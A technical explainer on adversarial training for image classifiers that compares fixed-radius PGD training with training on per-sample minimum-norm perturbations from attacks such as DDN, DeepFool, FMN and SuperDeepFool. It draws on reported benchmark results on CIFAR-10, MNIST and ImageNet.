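# Per-sample perturbation sizes in adversarial training with minimum-norm attacks, and their effect on clean accuracy

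## Adversarial training and the choice of perturbation size

Adversarial training makes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, more resistant to inputs altered to fool it. In each round, an algorithm alters the training samples so that the current model tends to misclassify them, and the model then learns to give them their correct labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but warns that it usually lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) data.

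Adversarial training usually sets one maximum perturbation size for every training sample. A less common approach finds the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction on each sample, and trains on a perturbation of about that size. These sizes can differ a great deal, because some samples lie much closer than others to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Theoretical and experimental results conflict on whether training on samples perturbed to about this boundary protects accuracy on unperturbed inputs or lowers it.

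### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a model to misclassify it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a neural network labels "microwave" once a faint pattern is added. The pattern is the perturbation, written δ, and adding it to the original image x gives the altered image x + δ. An attack is an algorithm that computes δ. The attacks most relevant here have full access to the network, including its weights.

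A network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of photographs in ten classes, such as bird, deer and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as a level from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one of these values. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each. The two limits are not interchangeable, since a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well above 0.5.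 The pattern on the retriever has an ℓ2 length of 0.7, but that image has far more pixels.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack whose perturbations are no larger than a radius ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats robust accuracy as a curve over ε, which starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows. The fall is steep for a network with no defence. On one such CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of only about 0.12 to cause a misclassification, and robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 0.1%.

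Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack, because a weaker attack misses some adversarial examples and so gives too high a figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the usual measuring tool, which combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than 30 points in eight.

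### Two problems an attack can solve

An attacker can fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most damaging one, or insist on a misclassification and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. As an optimisation problem, the fixed-size version is

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The minimum-norm version is

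minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where f(x + δ) is the class that the network predicts. In both problems x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The standard algorithm for the fixed-size problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD takes a short step in that direction. If the step leads out of the permitted region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, and then it repeats the process. For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

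xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the move back, or projection. (The procedure climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.) For an ℓ2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

Rony and colleagues explain that the minimum-norm problem is harder because its constraint concerns the network's prediction. Projecting a point onto a ball of known radius takes one line of arithmetic, but there is no such formula for projecting it onto the region where the network gives a wrong answer. Earlier minimum-norm attacks could take tens of thousands of gradient computations, too many to repeat throughout training, and the same paper introduced DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) as a faster alternative.

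A PGD attack with radius 0.5 shows whether it could fool the model within that radius, and the image it returns may lie well past the decision boundary. A minimum-norm attack returns an image just past the boundary, along with its distance from the original. An evaluator with this distance for every test image can compute robust accuracy at any radius by counting how many distances exceed it. For training, the distance is the more interesting output because it can set the perturbation size for each sample.

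### Fixed-radius training

The usual form of adversarial training builds on the fixed-size problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, over samples (x, y), of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted perturbation, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the loss at that perturbation. Others had formulated min-max objectives of this kind before, but according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the version with PGD became the standard way to do adversarial training.

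For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels. In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of images and shifts each one to a random point within that radius. It then runs seven PGD steps of 2 levels each while keeping the network's weights fixed. Finally, it computes the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels and updates the weights to reduce that loss, as in standard training. The weights have changed by the time the same image is used again, so the attack restarts from a new random point. Because each weight update requires seven attack steps, the method takes several times as much computation as standard training.

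For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that reducing the loss at one perturbed point helps with the nested problem as a whole, provided that point is the worst one. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

The radius enters this procedure as a single number. Nothing in it depends on how close a given image already is to being misclassified.

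### The usual cost in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) made the same comparison with a smaller network, ResNet-18, in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 83.2% and raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from zero to 42.3%.

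*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, between the 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and published results for standard models. AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard test (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). The last column below shows how far clean accuracy falls, on average, below that of a standard network of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

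| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

These averages are rougher than the same-network comparisons. For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact network and used the figure for a related one. About a quarter of the defended models in the two larger CIFAR groups also used extra training data, which probably makes the gap look smaller. The best defended models do considerably better than the average. The most robust one in the first row has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best standard CIFAR-10 model, which has a different design,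 reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the radius. Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at every ℓ∞ radius from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that small radii gave better clean accuracy and large ones better robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where they used a fixed radius of 16/255, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 75.8% to 51.0%. A developer who can set only one radius can choose the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, but has to use the same tradeoff for every image.

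### Two samples under one radius

The problem with a single radius is easiest to see in terms of distance. A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each predicted class, and the decision boundary is where the prediction changes. The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the nearest image that the model misclassifies. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines it by the minimum-norm problem above, as the length of the shortest perturbation that succeeds. Attacks only give an upper bound on the margin, because a successful perturbation proves that the margin is no larger than its length, but the attack may have missed a shorter one.

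Adversarial training might use a radius of 0.5 for two training images that the model classifies correctly, one with an ℓ2 margin of 0.2 and the other with a margin of 2.0.

Around the image with margin 0.2, the permitted region extends 0.3 past the decision boundary. PGD will normally find a misclassified point there with a high loss, and the weight update will push the boundary away from the image. Training will keep pushing it until the margin is at least 0.5, which may be impossible. If an image of another class lies 0.6 away, for example, it also needs a margin of 0.5, so the two permitted regions overlap and no boundary can satisfy both, however large the network. Balaji and colleagues give a real example from CIFAR-10, a training image of a bird whose permitted region, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, contains images of deer that are not in the training set. A network that learned to answer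 "bird" throughout the region would misclassify those deer if it encountered them later, which would lower clean accuracy.

For the image with margin 2.0, the model already classifies every point within the same 0.5 radius correctly. The image that PGD returns therefore usually has a low loss, so the sample has only a weak influence on the update. Its margin could shrink to just above 0.5 and the model would still be correct everywhere within the radius.

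Ding and colleagues proved that fixed-radius training raises a lower bound on a sample's margin when the radius is smaller than that margin. When the radius is larger, training raises an upper bound instead, which does not guarantee that the margin itself grows. They call using one ε for all samples "likely suboptimal".

Margins do vary this much in practice. When Rony and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ2 norm, its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 24.4% at 1.0. Roughly three test images in ten were therefore correctly classified with a margin below 0.5, while for about a quarter of the images the attacks found no adversarial perturbation of size 1.0 or less.

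A minimum-norm attack would give the two example images perturbations of about 0.2 and 2.0, although training methods usually cap the larger one. These sizes do not necessarily produce a better model. In a robustness test at radius 0.5, a margin of 0.3 counts as a failure and a margin of 2.0 earns no extra credit, so a method that relaxes the requirement on images near the decision boundary may gain clean accuracy but lose robust accuracy at that radius. The measured margin also depends on the current network. It may be small because the image resembles another class, which is a good reason for a small perturbation, or because the network has not yet learned to classify the image well, in which case a larger perturbation might be more useful.

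Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about boundary samples, which are correctly classified but have small margins. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that give these samples more weight in training and others that reduce their weight or their perturbations.

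## How DDN finds a sample's distance to the decision boundary

A training method that fits each perturbation to the sample's margin needs to estimate that margin for every image in every batch. In 2018 the most accurate ℓ2 minimum-norm attack was Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's, published in 2017. DDN is faster because it doesn't search for a suitable constant for each image, which takes most of the Carlini-Wagner attack's time.

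### The constant in a penalty attack

Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition in the minimum-norm problem, that the network must give a wrong answer, with a penalty, and minimised a sum:

minimise ‖δ‖² + C · max(Z_y − max Z_i, 0), where i runs over the wrong classes.

Z_i is the raw score, or logit, that the network gives class i for the altered image, and Z_y is the logit of the correct class. The penalty is therefore the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. The approach is attractive because ordinary gradient descent can minimise a sum like this.

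C, the weight on the penalty, is hard to choose. If it is too small, the perturbation stays so short that the network still classifies the image correctly, while too large a value makes the penalty dominate and the perturbation longer than necessary. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and found that the best C for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than undefended ones, so the best C for an image may change during training.

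The Carlini-Wagner attack deals with this by repeating the whole optimisation on each image for several values of C. Its usual configuration allows nine values, with up to 10,000 steps for each.

### The algorithm

DDN splits the perturbation into a direction and a length and updates them by separate rules, with no penalty and no C. The gradient determines the direction, and a yes-or-no test of the network's prediction determines the length.

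The algorithm keeps track of the current altered image x̃, a vector δ and a length r. At the start x̃ is the original image x, δ is zero and r is 1. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x̃, rescale it to length α, and add it to δ.
2. Check whether the network misclassifies x̃. If it does, multiply r by 1 − γ. If it does not, multiply r by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length r and add it to the original image: x̃ = x + r · δ/‖δ‖.
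4. Clip every value in x̃ to the range from 0 to 1, and round it to the nearest of the 256 levels that an image file can store.

After a fixed number of iterations K, the attack returns the misclassified x̃ that lay closest to x.

A trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the loss starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The gradient's length changes with it, so no single step size would suit the whole run. Step 1 therefore rescales the gradient so that only its direction matters. The step length α starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.01, so early steps can change the perturbation's direction substantially and later steps make small corrections.

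Step 2 tests the image from the previous iteration. In the first iteration, this is the original image, so r rises from 1 to 1 + γ for any correctly classified sample.

Step 3 places the new image exactly on a sphere of radius r around the original image x, whereas PGD also allows points inside the sphere. As r shrinks, the sphere may eventually just touch the decision boundary. At the point of contact, the gradient points directly away from x, in the same direction as δ, so adding it changes the perturbation's length but not its direction. This point is a natural candidate for the nearest point on the boundary, because the shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle.

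Rony and colleagues derived γ from the number of iterations they wanted to allow. The smallest possible change to a stored image moves one colour value by one level, which has a length of 1/255. Because step 4 rounds to whole levels, a change of just under 1.5 levels also becomes one level, so r has to be able to fall to about 1.5/255, or 3/510. If every iteration shrinks r, then after K iterations it has gone from r₀ to r₀(1 − γ)ᴷ. The requirement is

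r₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 3/510, which gives γ > 1 − (3/(510 r₀))^(1/K).

For r₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, and DDN uses γ = 0.05. A larger γ would cover the range in fewer iterations, but it would also make the perturbation jump further back and forth across the boundary.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary and a correctly classified image lies 0.5 from it. The gradient then points straight at the boundary from everywhere, so DDN has the right direction after one iteration and only has to find the perturbation's length. With r starting at 1, γ = 0.05, and no clipping or rounding, the length changes as follows.

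| Iteration | Length r | Does the network misclassify the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | original image | no |
| 1 | 1.050 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | yes |
| 3 | 0.948 | yes |
| 10 | 0.662 | yes |
| 15 | 0.512 | yes |
| 16 | 0.486 | no |
| 17 | 0.511 | yes |
| 18 | 0.485 | no |
| 33 | 0.5007 | yes |
| 34 | 0.4756 | no |
| 35 | 0.4994 | no |
| 36 | 0.5244 | yes |
| 74 | 0.50002 | yes |

From the first iteration on, r shrinks by 5% each time, so its value at iteration k is 1.05 × 0.95ᵏ⁻¹. It drops below the true distance of 0.5 when k − 1 exceeds ln(0.5/1.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 14.5, which first happens at iteration 16. The shortest successful perturbation so far has a length of 0.512, 2.4% more than the true distance.

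After that, r alternates between the two sides of the boundary. A 5% decrease followed by a 5% increase multiplies r by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so each pair of iterations lowers it by 0.25%. The successful lengths fall from 0.512 to 0.511 and eventually to 0.5007 at iteration 33. Two iterations later r reaches 0.4994, just short of the boundary, so DDN has to increase it a second time in a row, to 0.524, and the slow decrease begins again. This drift makes the search much finer than the 5% steps alone would allow, and the best result within 100 iterations is 0.50002.

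The number of iterations before the first crossing depends on how far the true distance is from the starting length. If the two images discussed earlier also had flat boundaries, r would cross the boundary at iteration 34 for the image with margin 0.2 and at iteration 15 for the image with margin 2.0. An attack that stopped after 20 iterations would return 0.396 for the image with margin 0.2, about twice its true distance.

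For a real network, DDN has to find the direction as well, since the boundary curves and the gradient changes from point to point.

### The 2018 tests

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with DeepFool, a fast attack introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). They attacked undefended networks using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The medians below count each failed attack as the size of perturbation that would turn the image uniform grey.

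| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 length | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.291 | 98 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 1.451 | 100 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 1.434 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.133 | 100 |
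| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.132 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 |
| | DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 |
| | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.319 | 1,000 |

With 100 iterations, DDN's median perturbation was within 3% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and smaller on the other two datasets. DDN took about ten minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. When the researchers limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 iterations, its best median on ImageNet was 0.959, three times DDN's.

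DeepFool needed even less computation than DDN, and its median perturbation on ImageNet was smaller. But it performed poorly on networks that already had some robustness, as a network does midway through adversarial training. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation was 0.958 for DeepFool and 0.588 for DDN. On their MNIST network, the medians were 5.29 and 1.90. Evaluating the CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool alone would have given a robust accuracy of 64.7% at a radius of 0.5, instead of 56.1%.

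### Other ways to estimate the distance

Several attacks estimate the same distance differently. DeepFool starts from the linear case, which has an exact formula. If a two-class classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts by its sign, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation is parallel to w. Because a neural network is not linear, DeepFool uses a linear approximation of the network at the current image, moves the image to the nearest point on that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each other class in this way and moves towards the closest. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to ensure that the image crosses the boundary. In the linear example above, DeepFool would need one step and would return 0.51.

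DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out that it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest path from the current image, and the method has no step for bringing the result back towards the original. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) examined how far DeepFool's results fall short. On a CIFAR-10 network, most of its perturbations still worked after being shrunk by nearly 10%, so the attack was overshooting the boundary. The perturbations also met the boundary at the wrong angle. The shortest perturbation meets it at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between δ and the perpendicular is 1. DeepFool's cosine averaged 0.89 on a small, simple network but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two modern ones.

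SuperDeepFool, the attack that they proposed, adds a correction for the angle. It first runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, at some point x̃. It then computes w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary near x̃, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along w:

x_new = x + ((x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the boundary were flat, x_new would be the point on it closest to x. For example, a perturbation of length 0.6 at 30 degrees to the perpendicular would shrink to 0.52. Real boundaries curve, so x_new often falls back into the correct class. The attack then runs DeepFool again from x_new and repeats the correction until the corrected point is misclassified. This usually takes no more than five or six rounds. The average cosine on the two modern networks rose to 0.72 and 0.80.

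FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also uses linear approximations. It moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. Each step requires a fairly computationally heavy projection and a gradient for every class, so FAB is slow on datasets with many classes.

FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), is the attack most similar to DDN. It also alternates between a gradient step and an adjustment of the length, but most of the details differ. Until FMN has found a first adversarial example, it sets the length from a linear estimate like DeepFool's, adding to the current length the correct class's remaining lead divided by the length of that lead's gradient, so the user does not have to choose a starting length. *HO-FMN*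 (2024), a later study of how to tune the attack, describes a version that begins with no limit on the length. In the linear example, the estimate would be exactly 0.5 at the first attempt. After the first success, FMN multiplies the length by 1 + γ or 1 − γ as DDN does, but γ shrinks over the run, which damps the oscillation. FMN also lets the perturbation be shorter than the current limit, whereas DDN always stretches it to the full length. This matters for norms other than ℓ2, in which the stretching can stop the attack from finding a good direction. DDN works only in ℓ2, while FMN also covers ℓ∞ and two norms that favour changes to few pixels.

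ALMA, which three of DDN's inventors published with a colleague in 2021, returns to using a penalty. It adjusts the penalty's weight during the run using the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation, and so avoids the repeated runs that make the Carlini-Wagner attack so slow.

### Accuracy and cost

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these attacks on the same networks. Each cell below shows the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations and, in brackets, the average number of gradient computations per image. All the attacks are designed to minimize the perturbation's length, so a lower median means a more accurate estimate of the distance to the boundary, as long as the attack succeeds on nearly every image. The success rates were all above 97%.

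| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard network | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard network | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | not tested | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | not tested | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.73 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.77 (210) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
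| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.68 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.65 (46) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool has the lowest median perturbation size in every column and needs much less computation than every other attack except DeepFool. DDN matched the best attack available in 2018 but now looks mediocre. Its median is 12% above SuperDeepFool's on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 38% above it on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. When the researchers added a final search along the line between the original image and the result, DeepFool's median on a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.19 to 0.16, but DDN's fell only from 0.13 to 0.12 and hardly changed on three adversarially trained networks. This shows that DDN's larger perturbations don't come from overshooting the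 boundary at the end of the run, but from often reaching the boundary at a point that isn't the nearest to the original image.

These comparisons come from the inventors of the winning attack, and DDN does better in other tests. Pintor and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with several settings of each attack and kept the best result for each image. DDN's median distances were 0.64, 0.73 and 0.91, and FMN's were 0.61, 0.69 and 0.91. With one setting for all images, the two attacks performed about equally. DDN was also slightly faster per query (one pass of an image through the network), and it came within 10% of its own 1,000-query result after an average of 13, 20 and 4 queries on the three networks. The tests included several starting lengths, which probably helped. Fast convergence matters for training, where even 100 iterations per image take a lot of compute.

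DDN's settings matter more on networks that are harder to attack. One of the MNIST networks in the same tests used IBP, a defence that trains a network on mathematically guaranteed bounds. DDN's median perturbation size on it was 0.79 when the researchers tuned DDN for each image and 1.15 with a single setting. In the *SuperDeepFool* tests, on what appears to be the same network, the medians were 1.46 for DDN and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool. If it is the same network, DDN tuned for each image found perturbations a little over half as long as those from SuperDeepFool, which had beaten DDN everywhere else.

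However, small differences between papers mean little. Three groups have reported DDN's median perturbation size on the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Rony and colleagues, as 0.82, 0.91 and 0.73. They may have used different test images, or differed in how they counted images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give two medians for FMN on this network, 1.10 and 1.43, from different tests. The ranking of attacks within a single test is more reliable than any of the absolute values.

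### Upper bounds on the true distance

All of these attacks give only an upper bound on the margin, since a shorter perturbation may exist in another direction. For example, an image may lie 0.5 from one class and 0.3 from another, with a gradient that points towards the more distant class. DDN may then follow the gradient, oscillate around 0.5, and return 0.5 no matter how many iterations it runs. Oscillation around a boundary therefore does not show that the boundary is the nearest one.

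Running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image gives a tighter bound on the distance, and the improvement shows how much shorter the individual attacks' perturbations could have been. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, DDN had the lowest median of the three attacks in the 2018 tests, at 1.90. Taking the best of the three for each image lowered the median to 1.83.

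Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned this idea into a systematic method. For ℓ2 they started with six minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and ALMA but not SuperDeepFool, and ran them on 17 defended networks. For each image, they took the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks had found as the best available estimate of the distance. They then looked for a cheap combination that would come close to these estimates. Their procedure starts with nothing and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query. (They count forward and backward passes separately, so 100 iterations of DDN cost 200 queries.)

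With totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, the procedure allocated queries to the attacks ALMA, PDGD and a minimum-norm version of the PGD variant in AutoAttack, but none to DDN or FMN. The procedure counts only what an attack adds to those already chosen, so DDN may still be a good estimator on its own. But the chosen attacks found most of what DDN finds, so DDN is no longer an obvious choice for measuring distances as accurately as possible. Even the smallest combination uses 20 times as many queries as a 100-iteration DDN run, which would make it hard to use in training.

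The combinations also found successful perturbations that AutoAttack missed. On 13 networks not used in the selection, ℓ2 robust accuracy at the standard radius was never higher under the combinations than under AutoAttack, and with 12,000 queries it was 1.5 points lower on average. On one ImageNet network, it was 15.5% under the combinations and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which means AutoAttack missed a successful perturbation within the radius for nearly 5% of the test images.

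Comparing attacks with each other cannot show how far the best attack's result is from the true distance. An exact solver can show this, but only for very small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether any perturbation within a given radius changes a network's prediction is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a practical amount of time.

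Marro and Lombardi then computed exact ℓ∞ distances for more than 2,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on networks with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time. For comparison, they ran a pool of seven simpler methods, which included DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD but not DDN, and kept the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. The pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A version with settings that required less computation was about as accurate and ran on a single desktop computer in about eight hours.

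The result is encouraging, but it does not carry over directly to DDN in adversarial training. It concerns a different norm and a pool of attacks, and the CIFAR-10 networks were so small that even the undefended ones classified only about half of the images correctly. The wide networks common in CIFAR-10 research have tens of millions of parameters, far too many for an exact solver. The researchers also had to leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver could not establish the exact distance, and these may be the harder cases.

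The errors in this experiment were also very regular, so a straight line predicted the true distance from the estimated one with an R² of about 0.99 on both datasets. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be nearly as useful as an exact one, because a user could correct for it. For a training method that sets perturbation sizes from these distances, errors that vary from image to image matter more than a consistent one, because they change the size of one sample's perturbation relative to another's.

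## Training a network on DDN examples

DDN uses 100 gradient computations per image, which makes it fast enough to run inside a training loop. In the paper that introduced the attack, Rony and colleagues trained a network on the shortest perturbation DDN could find for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who invented DeepFool, had already tried training on minimum-norm perturbations in 2015, and their results gave an early reason to keep the perturbations small.

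### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took four trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and used DeepFool to push the training images just past the decision boundary. They then trained each network for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on the perturbed images alone.

For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the networks on images from the fast gradient sign method. This attack changes every colour value by the same amount in a single step, and it uses the same step size for all the images. With a step just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, the perturbations were on average 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's.

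| Network | Clean accuracy without perturbed images | After DeepFool fine-tuning | After fast gradient sign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.0% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.3% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 88.5% | 88.8% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 77.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning on DeepFool's images slightly raised clean accuracy on all four networks, while fine-tuning on the larger fast gradient sign perturbations lowered it by 3 to 10 points. DeepFool fine-tuning also increased robustness, measured as the average distance to the decision boundary relative to the image's norm, by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Fine-tuning on fast gradient sign images sometimes reduced robustness.

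Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the second set of images was "overly perturbed". To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before fine-tuning, which changes their size but not their direction. The network became less robust as the perturbations grew. This may be because larger perturbations can make the training labels wrong. In one of their illustrations, a handwritten 1 begins to look like a 7 as its perturbation grows, but its label is still 1.

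This is good evidence that perturbations well past the boundary can reduce robustness. The evidence on clean accuracy is weaker, because it comes from comparing two attacks that differ in direction as well as size. The gains from DeepFool fine-tuning were only 0.2 or 0.3 points on three of the networks. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training, since the figures in the first column match the networks' accuracies before any fine-tuning, and the extra epochs used half the original learning rate (the size of the weight updates).

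The method was also far from full adversarial training. It used the same perturbed images for all five epochs, although the decision boundary moves as the weights change. On Network in Network, DeepFool's average perturbation was only 2.3% of the image's length, and a 40% increase would make it about 3.2%. The true increase may have been smaller, because DeepFool overestimates distances on more robust networks.

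### One training step, for four kinds of sample

DDN training attacks the current network afresh at every step, so the perturbations change as the boundary moves. For each image x, DDN returns a perturbation δ. If δ is longer than the cap ε, the method shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. It then updates the weights to

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ′, y), where δ′ = δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖).

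The loss is computed only on the perturbed image. Rony and colleagues aimed to push the decision boundary away from x in each iteration. They acknowledged that their method lacks the theoretical guarantee behind fixed-radius training, because the nearest adversarial example is not generally the worst point within a given radius. But PGD only approximates that worst point, so they argued for comparing the two methods experimentally. Ding and colleagues later proved that a suitable step to reduce a similar loss at the shortest successful perturbation increases the margin, and they based their method, MMA training, on this result.

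The step's effect on a sample depends on how the network currently classifies it and how far the sample is from the decision boundary. The cases below use a cap of 1, the value used for CIFAR-10.

When the network already misclassifies an image, DDN's test for misclassification succeeds from the start, so the attack multiplies the perturbation's length by 0.95 in every iteration. After 100 iterations, the length has fallen from 1 to about 0.006. Rounding to whole colour levels removes such a small perturbation unless it is concentrated in a few values. The network therefore trains on the original image, or on one almost identical to it, as in standard training.

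When an image's margin is smaller than the cap (0.2, for example), it receives a perturbation of about the same size as the margin, which takes it just across the boundary. At the boundary, the correct class ties with another class for the highest probability. With ten classes, its probability must be between 1/10 and 1/2, so the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30 no matter how small the margin is.

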